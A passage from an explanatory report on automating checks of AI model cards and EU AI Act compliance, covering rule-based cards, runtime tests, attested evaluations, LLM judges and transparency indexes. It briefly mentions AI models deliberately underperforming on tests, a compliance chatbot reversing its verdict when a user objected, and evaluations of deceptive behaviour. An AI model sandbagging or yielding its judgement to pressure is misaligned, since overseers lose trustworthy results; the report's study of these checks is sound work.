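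The 0% for intended use is probably too low. Mehraj and colleagues found some information on intended use in 69 of their 90 cards, so it is unlikely that none of 97,940 models had any. The generator probably failed to recognise the information in ordinary prose, and Erfan and colleagues accept that its extraction method may affect which fields appear. A regulator who relied on these files would accept thousands of empty descriptions, and would also wrongly accuse many thousands of developers of leaving out the intended use.

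### The same score in two places

Rule 3 becomes much harder to apply when the two documents come from different organisations. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks in *Evaluation Cards*. One source might call a model "gpt-4", another "gpt-4-0613" and a third "OpenAI GPT-4". Unless the software treats these names as the same model, it cannot compare their scores. But "gpt-4-0613" is a dated version, so merging the names could hide a difference between versions. Benchmark names are ambiguous too, because a score "on MATH" may cover the whole benchmark, a 500-question selection or one topic. Reuel and colleagues therefore classify each score at five levels, from the family of benchmarks down to the scoring rule.

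Even after matching the names, software usually has nothing to compare, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of scores differed by more than the 5% limit set by Reuel and colleagues. An error could explain such a gap, but so could different settings or, on a short test, chance alone. Software usually can't determine which explanation is right, because 96.5% of the results lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. On 180 pairs reported by both developers and outside testers, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outside testers gave about 17%.

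### Compliance Cards: a law as if-then rules

*Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) used fields and rules to predict whether an AI product complies with the EU AI Act. The aim was to make compliance easier to assess when a company builds a product from one supplier's model and another's data. The Act's requirements for the product depend on facts about both, and perhaps no single company knows them all. Reviewing the documents by hand is also slow. The Commission's impact assessment estimated that it takes one to two and a half days and costs €3,000 to €7,500 for AI that serves as a safety component of a product.

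Their system has three kinds of card, each a file of attributes with simple values such as true or false. Suppose a company builds a tool for screening job applicants by training Osprey-2 further on a dataset of old applications. The company fills in a project card with the tool's purpose, whether it is for sale in the EU, and what the company has done about matters such as risk management and human oversight. The supplier of the applications fills in a data card and Osprey-2's developer fills in a model card, and none of the three needs to speak to the others.

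The algorithm is a Python program made of if-then statements. It uses some attributes of the project card to determine whether the Act applies and which category the product belongs in. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use, so the program applies the requirements for high-risk systems and checks all three cards for the relevant attributes. For example, if the data card recorded that nobody had examined the applications for possible bias, that would count against the tool under a rule based on Article 10. The program then predicts whether the product as a whole complies. The company could swap in a different dataset and get a new prediction immediately.

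The program doesn't interpret text, but people have to interpret the law before it can run. Article 10 requires an examination for "possible biases", and a supplier who enters "true" has decided that what it did was enough. One supplier might enter "true" after a six-month study and another after a quick look at the ratio of men to women, and the program treats both answers the same. Suppliers also have a reason to enter "true", because "false" could lose them a customer.

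Marino and colleagues left the accuracy of the predictions and the verification of the cards to future work. They also planned to have language models fill in the cards from existing documents. This would save time, but the model would then make the same judgements about what counts as enough while knowing less than the supplier about what happened.

### Governance-as-Code: tests on the running system

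Software can get some facts from the AI system itself, so nobody has to enter them in a form. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) presents 43 pass-or-fail tests for the EU AI Act that run before a company releases an AI system and while people use it.

| Subject | Articles | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | 8 | Have the system's source documents changed since the last assessment? |
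| Data and documentation | 10, 11, 53 | 7 | Is the model supplier's summary of its training data available in machine-readable form? |
| Outputs | 10, 13, 50 | 5 | Does advice change with the user's apparent age or gender? |
| Record-keeping | 12 | 7 | Would the log show signs of tampering? |
| Human oversight | 14 | 7 | Do people review enough of the answers? |
| Robustness | 15 | 9 | How often does the system resist attacks? |

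The test for changed documents is as mechanical as the rules for Osprey-2's card. It compares a hash of the current document collection with the hash from the last assessment, and fails if they differ. One of the two systems in the study was a high-risk advisory chatbot that looked up its answers in 84,000 documents, which the company replaced every week. Over three replacements, the share of answers with made-up content rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, while the chatbot's documentation stayed the same.

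Other tests need a number that the Act doesn't supply. Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of robustness, which Paul and Nandy turn into

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

where the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard, the baseline is the level that the company claimed in its documentation, and the tolerance is how much decline it will accept. A company that claimed to resist 95% of attacks, with a tolerance of 3 points and a floor of 90%, would need 92%. Had it claimed only 85%, it would need 90%, so a modest claim makes the test easier. The software stores all three numbers with their sources, and an assessor who thinks the floor is too low can say so. This is a real improvement on an auditor's unexplained verdict, although the choice of floor is still a matter of judgement.

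The bias test measures eight features of the chatbot's answers, such as how strongly they recommend something and how much they hedge. The chatbot passes if none of these features shows a statistically significant difference between groups of users. Smaller samples are less likely to show significant differences, so a company could improve its chance of passing by testing fewer questions, unless the rule sets a minimum.

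The second system wrote marketing copy. The tests found all twelve problems that a team of lawyers and engineers had found by hand, eight in the chatbot and four in the copywriting system. Auditing the chatbot took 18 hours with the tests, down from 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures that the tests had flagged. The 18 hours presumably exclude the time spent writing the 43 tests, which would have taken far longer than the remaining four hours.

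The tests found all twelve problems that the manual audit found, but even if these were independent findings from a random sample of systems, that result would be compatible with tests that miss about a fifth of problems. The manual audit was also the standard of comparison, so a problem that both methods missed would not show up. Paul and Nandy don't report how many false alarms the tests raised, or whether they wrote the tests before they knew what the auditors had found. Three of the copywriter's four problems may be worth fixing but aren't violations, because they fall under Articles 10, 11 and 15, which bind only high-risk systems, and Paul and Nandy class the copywriter as limited-risk.

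The study makes a good case for automating repeat checks once people have agreed on what the law requires. Annual or quarterly audits would miss weekly changes. ETSI, a European standards body, published a framework for continuous auditing in 2026. But Paul and Nandy point out that it isn't a harmonised standard, the kind that creates a legal presumption of compliance, and that it doesn't specify which changes to a language model should trigger a new check.

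### Proving that a test produced a score

An outside reader of Osprey-2's card can't run tests on the company's servers, so they have to trust the company's figure of 12%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported results as giving "very little confidence" on their own. The usual evaluation tools do little to make such results more trustworthy. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the evaluation services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI did not cryptographically sign their results. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a common format for reports, but the reports are plain files that anyone who handles them could edit. A digital signature would reveal later edits, but a developer can still sign a made-up number.

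Hardware attestation goes further by having a computer chip sign the result of a test that ran inside it. The chip has a sealed area, called an enclave, whose memory it encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens there. It also holds a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign statements. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that works as follows:

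1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the code that will run them.
2. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a hash of the software inside it. The developer and the auditor check this before sending anything.
3. The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material.
4. The enclave runs the test. The chip signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
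5. The statement goes into a public log. When people later use the model in an enclave, they can check that it has the same hash as the model that took the test.

For Osprey-2, the statement would amount to "the model with hash A, on the questions with hash B, run by code with hash C, scored 12%". A program can verify the signature and compare the hashes and the score with those in the card. So attestation makes one kind of truth check deterministic, which no rule about the card's contents could do. In *Laminator*, Gunn and Asokan (2024) proposed attesting to many of a card's entries this way, including facts about training, to stop developers from putting false information in their cards.

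The prototype from Schnabl and colleagues cost about 22 times as much to run as the same kind of test on an ordinary graphics processor. It could also hold only a compressed copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 51% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 59% for the uncompressed model. A similar drop on a misuse test could move a model from above the threshold to below it. The chip's statements would correctly show that the developer had made the tested copy from the original, but not that the original was equally safe.

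Newer hardware has removed most of the computing overhead. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an Nvidia processor. They expect the enclave to slow the computing by less than 5%. The questions came from a private set that no model had seen. Google kept its model secret, and the non-profit evaluator AVERI kept the questions secret from Google. Legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

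AVERI still had to trust Google. Some of Google's code was closed to inspection and was not limited to a list of approved operations, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google also owned the model and the cloud it ran on. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, describe these as problems for future work. Even a perfect version would depend on the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who obtained the secret keys could forge a statement.

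An attestation cannot show that the test was the right one. A hash identifies a set of questions exactly, but it is just as valid for ten trivia questions in a file named "biology misuse" as for a careful biology test. If OpenAI had run its misconfigured HealthBench tests in an enclave, the chip would have signed the wrong results. A signed score also would not reveal whether the developer had trained the model on the questions or whether the model had deliberately done badly.

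A developer can also choose which results to show. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tried 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the best. All 27 scores could have had genuine attestations, and readers would still need a record of every run to notice the selection. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and the regulator choose the test before the enclave starts, so the value of the signed 12% depends on how well they understand biological misuse.

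## How well do language models judge whether a document shows compliance with a law?

A signed test result can prove that a model scored 12%, but judging whether a paragraph on human oversight satisfies Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires reading the paragraph and comparing it with the article. An LLM judge can do this in minutes, and the best ones agree fairly closely with legal experts on short, invented excerpts. There is much less evidence about real documents.

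### From a law to a grade

Suppose the company that built a tool for screening job applicants on Osprey-2 wants to check its documentation against the EU AI Act. An LLM judge would typically work in four steps:

1. Split the law into provisions. One of them would be the rule in Article 10 that the provider must examine its data for possible biases.
2. Match passages to provisions. The section on the old job applications bears on this rule, while the company's contact details don't.
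3. Grade each match on a scale.
4. Give a reason for the grade, and often a suggested fix.

A mistake in the second step is easy to overlook. If the software wrongly marks a passage as irrelevant to a provision, the model never grades the pair, and the report shows no problem.

PASTA, the tool that Yang and colleagues built, follows this pattern. The user fills in a model card with 23 sections, most of them limited to 60 words or fewer. A language model scores how relevant each section is to each article of a law, from 0 to 5, and the software generally drops pairs that score 0 or 1. In one test this cut the number of pairs from 4,907 to 2,204, a 55.1% reduction. (Yang and colleagues report a 44.9% reduction, which is actually the share that remained.) Claude Sonnet 4 then grades each remaining pair from 0 (no violation) to 5 (clear violation). It receives 10 to 15 pairs at a time, because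 larger batches made its answers shorter and less accurate.

PASTA's $3 check covers the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law, California's privacy law, Colorado's AI law and a Canadian bill. Adding a law is also cheap. The EU AI Act took just over two minutes to prepare and cost $4.44. But PASTA's findings can be trivial. In a sample of its output, it gave a score of 3, meaning "possible risk", because the name "Crop Health Monitor" might imply that the system monitored crops in real time.

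### Ten models and 120 invented excerpts

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested the grading step on its own. The models had to read prose, whereas Marino's earlier Compliance Cards relied on suppliers to enter "true" or "false". Each excerpt came with the article that applied to it, so the models didn't have to search the law or a long document.

Real technical documentation is mostly confidential, and paying experts to write some would have cost too much. Marino and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, invent high-risk systems for eight uses, including credit scoring and monitoring students during exams, and then write 120 excerpts of technical documentation, each about one system and one article. The five articles cover risk management (Article 9), data (10), record-keeping (12), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15).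 The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards subtle violations.

Two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student graded the excerpts. Three of the six read each excerpt and rated the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how plausible the excerpts were as documentation, with a median of 4 out of 5. Ten language models then graded the same excerpts with nearly the same instructions, and the researchers compared each model's grade with the median of the three human grades.

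One excerpt describes SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, a system for predicting road hazards. Its training data came mainly from wealthy central districts. Outlying areas had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and risk scores for incidents there were 17% lower on average. The provider had partly corrected the problem and warned users about the rest. The experts scored the excerpt 2, 3 and 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave it a 3, on the grounds that the provider had documented the bias thoroughly without resolving it. The expert who gave a 2 explained that Article 10 has few clear-cut requirements, so it was hard to say what would deserve a 1.

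The table shows the results for all ten models. Its kappa values are weighted so that a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Mean absolute error | Graded above the experts | Graded below the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
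| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.592 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.625 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.658 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.692 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the median expert score exactly on 72 of the 120 excerpts and was within one point on all but 7. Marino and colleagues report that it had the best kappa and the lowest mean absolute error, but their table shows a slightly lower error for GPT-5. The two models' total errors differ by only one point across all the excerpts, so their order hardly matters.

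If the grade decides whether a document passes, a judge can be within one point of the experts and still get the result wrong. Marino and colleagues sorted the grades into two groups, counting 4 and 5 as compliant and 1 to 3 as non-compliant, so a judge that gives a 4 where the experts gave a 3 has produced a false pass.

They also tested whether each model could replace a human annotator. For each of three annotators, they checked whether the model's grades or that person's grades were closer to those of the other annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an adequate substitute for all three, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two. The other seven models couldn't replace any of them, even though GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had kappas above 0.77. A toolmaker who reported only the kappa would overstate how well these models could replace lawyers.

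The judge also needs the text of the law. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654 when the researchers withheld the articles. Legal training was no substitute for a strong general model. Saul-54B, an open model trained for legal work, reached 0.596, lower than any of the ten other models.

### Lenient judges and harsh prompts

Over-grading is more dangerous for a regulator than under-grading because it produces false passes. o3 mini graded higher than the experts on 54.2% of excerpts and lower on only 1.7%. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini also had a strong bias towards compliance, although the prompt specified "rigorous but fair" grades.

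Only five of the ten models were lenient, grading higher than the experts on average. The other five, including the two with the highest kappas, graded lower. A toolmaker therefore has to measure how its model's grades differ from experts' grades, and measure again whenever it changes the model.

Asking GPT-4o to grade more strictly reduced its average leniency but made its grades agree less with the experts'. When Marino and colleagues told it to be critical and "harsh but fair", its bias (the average of the model's grade minus the experts' grade) fell from 0.46 to 0.13. Its mean absolute error rose from 0.56 to 0.64, its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722, and its rank correlation with the experts fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

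Bias can fall while accuracy gets worse because grades that are too high and grades that are too low cancel out. The published averages are enough to separate the two:

| GPT-4o's prompt | Points too high, all excerpts | Points too low, all excerpts | Net | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rigorous but fair" | 61 | 6 | +55 | 67 |
| "Harsh but fair" | 46 | 31 | +15 | 77 |

The harsh prompt reduced over-grading by 15 points but increased under-grading by 25 points, so most of the improvement in bias came from new mistakes in the other direction. The rank correlation also fell. Lowering every grade by a similar amount would have left the order of the excerpts much the same, so the prompt must also have made GPT-4o worse at telling better excerpts from worse ones.

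A harsh prompt might still make sense for a regulator who cares far more about false passes than false alarms. The researchers tried it only on GPT-4o. It would probably increase the bias of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already graded lower than the experts.

### When the experts disagree

All these figures treat the median expert as correct, but the experts often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. The experts had little guidance for settling their differences, because courts hadn't interpreted the AI Act and the technical standards meant to make it concrete were unfinished.

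Two of the six annotators accounted for much of the disagreement. On average, one graded about 0.9 points lower than the others, and the other graded 0.6 points higher. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. The researchers rightly kept them in, because dropping people after seeing their grades would have made the task look more objective than it is. A company that hires a single assessor might get one as strict or as lenient as these two.

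Taking the median of three grades reduces the effect of one strict or lenient annotator, but it also hides disagreement. On one excerpt about credit scoring and risk management, the grades were 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model's grade of 5 would count as exactly right and a grade of 1 as four points wrong, even though one of the three experts thought compliance very unlikely. If that expert noticed something the other two missed, the benchmark would penalise a model that gave a low grade for the same reason.

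The substitution test supports only the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with these annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. It is a fairer comparison than setting Gemini's 0.863 against the experts' 0.651, which would make the model look more reliable than the experts. The experts' figure compares individuals with each other, while Gemini's compares one model with a median, which is steadier than any individual.

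High agreement with the experts also can't show that a grade is legally correct, because a court might side with the strict annotator. Until there are rulings or detailed guidance, a model that matches the experts predicts what people with legal training would probably think. That is useful to a company preparing for an audit, but it doesn't establish whether the company complies.

### What the excerpts leave out

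GPT-4.1 mini generated the violations from a prompt that ruled out "lies or missing details" in the documentation. Every violation had to be a flaw in the system, and the documentation had to be consistent with that flaw. SafeRoute's provider, for example, reports its unrepresentative data and gives the percentages. A real provider might write only "we trained the system on 3.2 million incidents from 25 districts".

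This was a sensible choice for a benchmark, because annotators can't grade a lie they can't detect. But it excludes two common failures, false statements and omissions. AIReg-Bench measures how well a model recognises a violation that the provider has described, and gives little indication of whether the model would notice that a provider had left out the outlying districts. Judging whether a published card is complete is a separate task with its own tests.

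In the two company deployments that Paul and Nandy studied, the documentation had identified none of the problems that the auditors and the software later found. An LLM judge reading only those documents might have rated them as vague, but it couldn't have detected that the share of made-up content in the chatbot's answers was rising.

The excerpts are also short, and each concerns a single article. In a 300-page system card, the bias figures might be on page 40 and the warning to users on page 210, and the judge would have to find and connect them. Human assessors can also ask questions. Compliance professionals told Marino and colleagues that an assessment often involves a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators, whereas the models gave one answer about a fixed text.

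The excerpts may also be easier for other language models to grade than human writing, because a language model wrote them. Most of them seem believable from their plausibility ratings, although the three experts gave SafeRoute 2, 3 and 5. Marino and colleagues invited anyone who holds real documentation to publish an anonymised version, which would be the best way to find out whether the generated excerpts are easier to grade.

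### PASTA's lawyers and users

Yang and colleagues compared PASTA with three licensed attorneys hired through the freelancing site Upwork. Each attorney rated all 324 pairings of 18 sections from three model cards with 18 articles from the EU AI Act and California's privacy law, which took 8.7 hours on average. PASTA agreed with the median attorney more closely on which rules applied (rank correlation 0.76) than on whether a card broke them (0.63).

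The attorneys agreed only moderately with each other. Their intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.59 for violation and 0.64 for relevance. When Yang and colleagues added PASTA as a fourth rater, the figures rose slightly, to 0.62 and 0.66. This suggests that PASTA disagreed with the attorneys no more than they disagreed among themselves.

PASTA's violation score was within one point of the attorneys' median score for 94% of pairs. However, most of the exact matches came from pairs with little or no violation, where a judge that always answered "0" would also do well. As the violations became more serious, PASTA increasingly scored them too low. Yang and colleagues call this tendency "conservative" and attribute it to caution, but in a compliance check a low violation score is the lenient answer.

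Yang and colleagues picked the six kinds of section to which PASTA itself had given the highest average violation scores, which limits the test further. If PASTA had wrongly given some other section a clean result on every article, the attorneys would never have seen it, so the study can't show how often this happens. Yang and colleagues also don't say where the model cards came from.

In a separate study, 12 AI practitioners used PASTA on systems they had built. Filling in the model card took them 28 minutes on average, and finding the problems in the resulting report took about six and a half. They gave the tool 73.5 on a standard usability scale where 68 is average. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence in spotting policy problems at 4.7 and their ability to find a fix at 3.9. Half discovered duties they hadn't considered, such as registering datasets. Of the seven who had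 described themselves as familiar with AI rules, five had overlooked major obligations.

This is good evidence that PASTA can teach developers about laws they don't know, but not that its judgments are accurate, because participants can feel confident about a false alarm too. One participant said they might delete any text that PASTA flagged, which would improve the card's score without changing the system.

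### Newer models and commercial checkers

The models tested in AIReg-Bench date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The newer models would probably agree with the experts more closely, but it is unclear by how much, because no judge can fully agree with three experts who disagree with each other.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested newer models on a related task, answering questions about the EU AI Act. It covered eight systems and 110 questions. When GPT-5.5 could look up excerpts of the Act, it satisfied every criterion on 89% of the questions. Only two of the five assistants built for regulatory work scored higher overall than all three general-purpose systems. Those two were correct about as often as GPT-5.5, and scored higher because their answers were shorter and their references more precise.

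The study's grading method may be more useful to makers of document checkers than its scores. Experts wrote up to five specific criteria for each question, and GPT-5.4 decided whether an answer met each one. A human reviewer checked 50 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. GPT-5.4 had given different verdicts on repeated checks in two of the 50 cases, so the agreement could have been 48 out of 50. A narrow question such as "does the answer say that the provider must do both?" leaves less room for disagreement than "how likely is it that this system complies?"

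Grading against written criteria still depends on the judgement of the people who write them. One question's criterion required a clear "no", but the systems tended to answer "not necessarily". GPT-5.4 judged each of their 16 answers three times and gave a fail in 45 of the 48 verdicts. Virgolin and colleagues accept that this may partly reflect the preference of the person who wrote the criterion. The experts had also refined their criteria using feedback from the same model that later did the grading, which may have made the agreement look better than it would with criteria from elsewhere.

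Some commercial checkers already use a similar approach. ValidMind's *Check documentation for compliance* (2025) describes a tool for banks that compares a model's documentation with American, British or Canadian rules on managing model risk. For each question on a checklist, the tool gives a finding and, where needed, a recommendation. The company says this reduces manual review, but its description includes no accuracy figures. Yang and colleagues looked at ten commercial governance platforms and found that several rely on a separate questionnaire for each law, while others scan code or monitor running systems. Developers also share free tools. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found one on Hugging Face that, according to its description, reviews model cards for completeness and compliance with the EU AI Act.

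Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 free public tools and concluded that they were suitable only for early orientation. Eight were questionnaires, and most of the 12 concentrated on working out a system's risk category, which is easier than judging whether a document shows compliance. Only four or five tools covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which include the five articles in AIReg-Bench. None of the 12 visibly checked whether the user's description was complete or consistent, so a user who misunderstood a term could get a confident answer based on a wrong description of their system.

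Tao and colleagues also found that one chatbot-based checker, given the same prompt, wrongly classed a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly classed it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its verdict from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The second verdict was correct, but a checker that changes its verdict when a user objects could also change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

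### How many of the flags would be wrong?

Even a checker with a low error rate can produce many false alarms if most documents are fine. In an invented example, a regulator receives 1,000 documents, of which 100 are deficient. Its checker catches 90% of the deficient documents and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so half of the 180 documents it flags are fine.

- Of the 100 deficient documents, it flags 90 and passes 10.
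- Of the 900 acceptable documents, it flags 90 and passes 810.

The checker flagged 180 documents, and half of those flags were wrong. It passed 820, and 10 of those should have been flagged. Its overall accuracy is therefore 90%, but someone who heard only that figure would probably expect nine out of ten flags to be right.

The result depends heavily on how many documents are deficient, and also on how lenient the checker is. The second row of the table below uses the same checker on a collection where two thirds of the documents are deficient, similar to the mix that Marino and colleagues aimed for in AIReg-Bench. The third row has 100 deficient documents again, but a more lenient checker that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

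| Invented case | Flags | Wrong flags | Passes | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deficient, original checker | 180 | 90 (50%) | 820 | 10 (1%) |
| 667 deficient, original checker | 633 | 33 (5%) | 367 | 67 (18%) |
| 100 deficient, lenient checker | 78 | 18 (23%) | 922 | 40 (4%) |

A toolmaker could truthfully report that 95% of the original checker's flags were right on the second collection, but a regulator who then used it on the first would find that only half were. The share of correct flags on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the share on another collection unless the two have a similar proportion of deficient documents.

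Users might like the lenient checker because about three quarters of its flags are right and it raises fewer than half as many as the stricter one. But it also passes four times as many deficient documents, and people who review only the flags would see the improvement without seeing those extra errors.

A model that raises many wrong flags may still save reviewers time. Marino and colleagues expected their annotators to spend about 20 minutes on each excerpt. At that rate, reviewers would need 333 hours to read all 1,000 documents, but only 60 to read the 180 flagged ones. They would still find 90 of the 100 deficient documents, provided that they didn't start dismissing flags without checking them after seeing so many wrong ones.

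To find the other ten, somebody has to read documents that the checker passed. A small sample isn't enough, because if the regulator picked 50 of the 820 passes at random, it would miss all ten slightly more than half the time.

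## What is missing from the model and system cards that developers publish?

The invented documents in AIReg-Bench were designed to have no missing details, but real cards have many, and the gaps vary by type of developer. Cards on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, usually cover the architecture and benchmark scores but include little about safety. The largest companies publish long accounts of their safety tests but disclose much less about training data and computing.

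### Fifty models for under $3

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) surveyed the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about using a model appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under 8. A presence check for the heading "Intended use" would miss most of the variants. This may be why OWASP's generator, in the study by Erfan and colleagues, found no intended use for any of 97,940 models.

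More than 90% of the 100 cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. Only about 20% mentioned interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs.

Mamirov and colleagues then built software to score 50 models out of 100 points. Safety evaluation is worth 25 points, and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, are worth 20. The software handles each item on the list in the same way:

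1. It writes search queries and collects passages from cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories.
2. Three language models separately label the item "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".
3. The majority label decides how many of the item's points the model gets.

The 50 models lost the most points on the items for deceptive behaviour (148 out of a possible 200, or 74%), hallucinations, meaning made-up content (124, or 62%), and child safety evaluations (116, or 58%). Each of these items is worth 4 points per model. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

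This ranking depends on the scoring weights as well as the documents. Results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, are worth 1 point per model, so developers could lose at most 50 points in total by not publishing them. They lose no points for omitting interpretability, the rarest topic in the Hugging Face cards, because it isn't on the scored list.

Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human graders, so the error rate of the three votes is unknown, but some errors seem likely. "Absent" means that the search found nothing, which can also happen when the information is deep in a long PDF. The labels don't include "not applicable", although the 50 models include vision systems, and a test of deceptive behaviour might make little sense for some of those. Taking a majority of three votes helps when one model makes a mistake, but all three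 use the same search results and will tend to share any mistake caused by them.

### 23 subsections or 36?

The Atlas paper describes its scoring list as 8 sections with 23 subsections, and repeats the number 23 in five places. But its table of the list has 36 rows, divided among the eight sections as 9, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5, 9 and 1.

A program that only compared the prose passages with each other would find no fault, since all five agree. To catch the mismatch, it would have to count the rows of the table and recognise that "subsections" in the text refers to them. This consistency check can't establish which number is right. However, the weights of the 36 rows add up to exactly 100 points, so the table is probably complete, and 23 may be left over from an earlier draft. If the software scored only 23 items, the published weights aren't the ones it used, and nobody could reproduce the scores from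 them.

### How xAI got 80% and an F

The Atlas puts xAI in its top group, with about 80%, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave the company 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score among 13 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave it an F, with 0.65 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and ranked it seventh of nine. The difference in dates explains little of this disagreement, because the Atlas is from December 2025 and the previous edition of the AI Safety Index, from that winter, had given xAI a D.

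The three scores measure different things. The Atlas measures whether public documents cover a list of topics, and 45 of its 100 points are for safety tests and critical risks. Mamirov and colleagues note that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on such topics, including refusals and resistance to attack. A company could lose every point for training data and for hardware, software and energy use, and still score 80. It could also earn full marks for describing a test in detail even if its model did badly on it.

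The transparency index scores companies on whether they disclose 100 particular facts. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing and labour that went into the model and 36 concern what happens after release, so a card that concentrates on safety tests adds little to a company's score.

For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, seven experts judge how responsibly each company behaves, using 37 indicators, public evidence and a company survey. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting a breach of the company's risk thresholds to a release decision. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't see how far the seven disagreed.

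Of the five checks, the Atlas mostly covers presence, though its step from "mentioned" to "detailed" also covers some fulfilment. The experts' grades are closer to a judgement of sufficiency. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is an index that tests models instead of documents, measuring how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Mamirov and colleagues call their percentages "compliance", which is unfortunate because a buyer could easily take 80% compliance to mean that xAI had met most of its legal duties or that its models were fairly safe.

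### What the largest companies don't disclose

The average score in the transparency index was 40.69, and IBM scored highest with 95. Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about their training data and computing, how people use their models, and the models' effects. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM's own summary of the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of the missing information may be in the files that companies keep for EU regulators, so leaving it out of a public card doesn't necessarily break the law.

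No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This omission affects almost every capability score in a card, because a model trained on the test questions may reproduce memorized answers instead of solving the problems.

The average in 2024 was 58, but companies' behaviour changed less than the fall suggests. The researchers replaced many of the indicators in 2025 and made several others stricter. Companies that write their own reports also tend to score higher, and Stanford CRFM reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit one, compared with 74% the year before. Some disclosures did disappear, though. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and none of them in 2025.

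For six companies, including xAI and Anthropic, the index team collected the information itself and used AI agents to look for anything it had missed. The agents found useful material, but the researchers still reviewed every piece by hand. The Atlas leaves out this review, which partly explains why it cost only $3 while the index took a year to produce.

### STREAM: what a reader needs to know about a test

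A card can have a detailed section on biological risk and still lack what an expert needs to interpret the scores. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list what such a section should contain. STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological skills, like the one on which the invented model Osprey-2 scored 12%. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

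- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test is about, which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and an example question
- **Construction and grading:** the number of questions, the answer format, and who or what graded the answers
- **Elicitation:** the model version, the safeguards that were active, and what the testers did to get the model's best performance
- **Model performance:** the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions
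- **Baselines:** how human experts did on the test, or why there is no such comparison
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, and what results would have changed that conclusion

A report gets 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for partly satisfying it and 0 otherwise. The standard defines what counts as full and partial satisfaction. On uncertainty, for example, a confidence interval earns half a point, and the full point also requires the number of test runs. Osprey-2's card would get 0 for both the number of questions and an example question. It might get 0.5 for its 20% threshold, but not the full point, because the card doesn't justify the threshold or state whether the company chose it before running the test.

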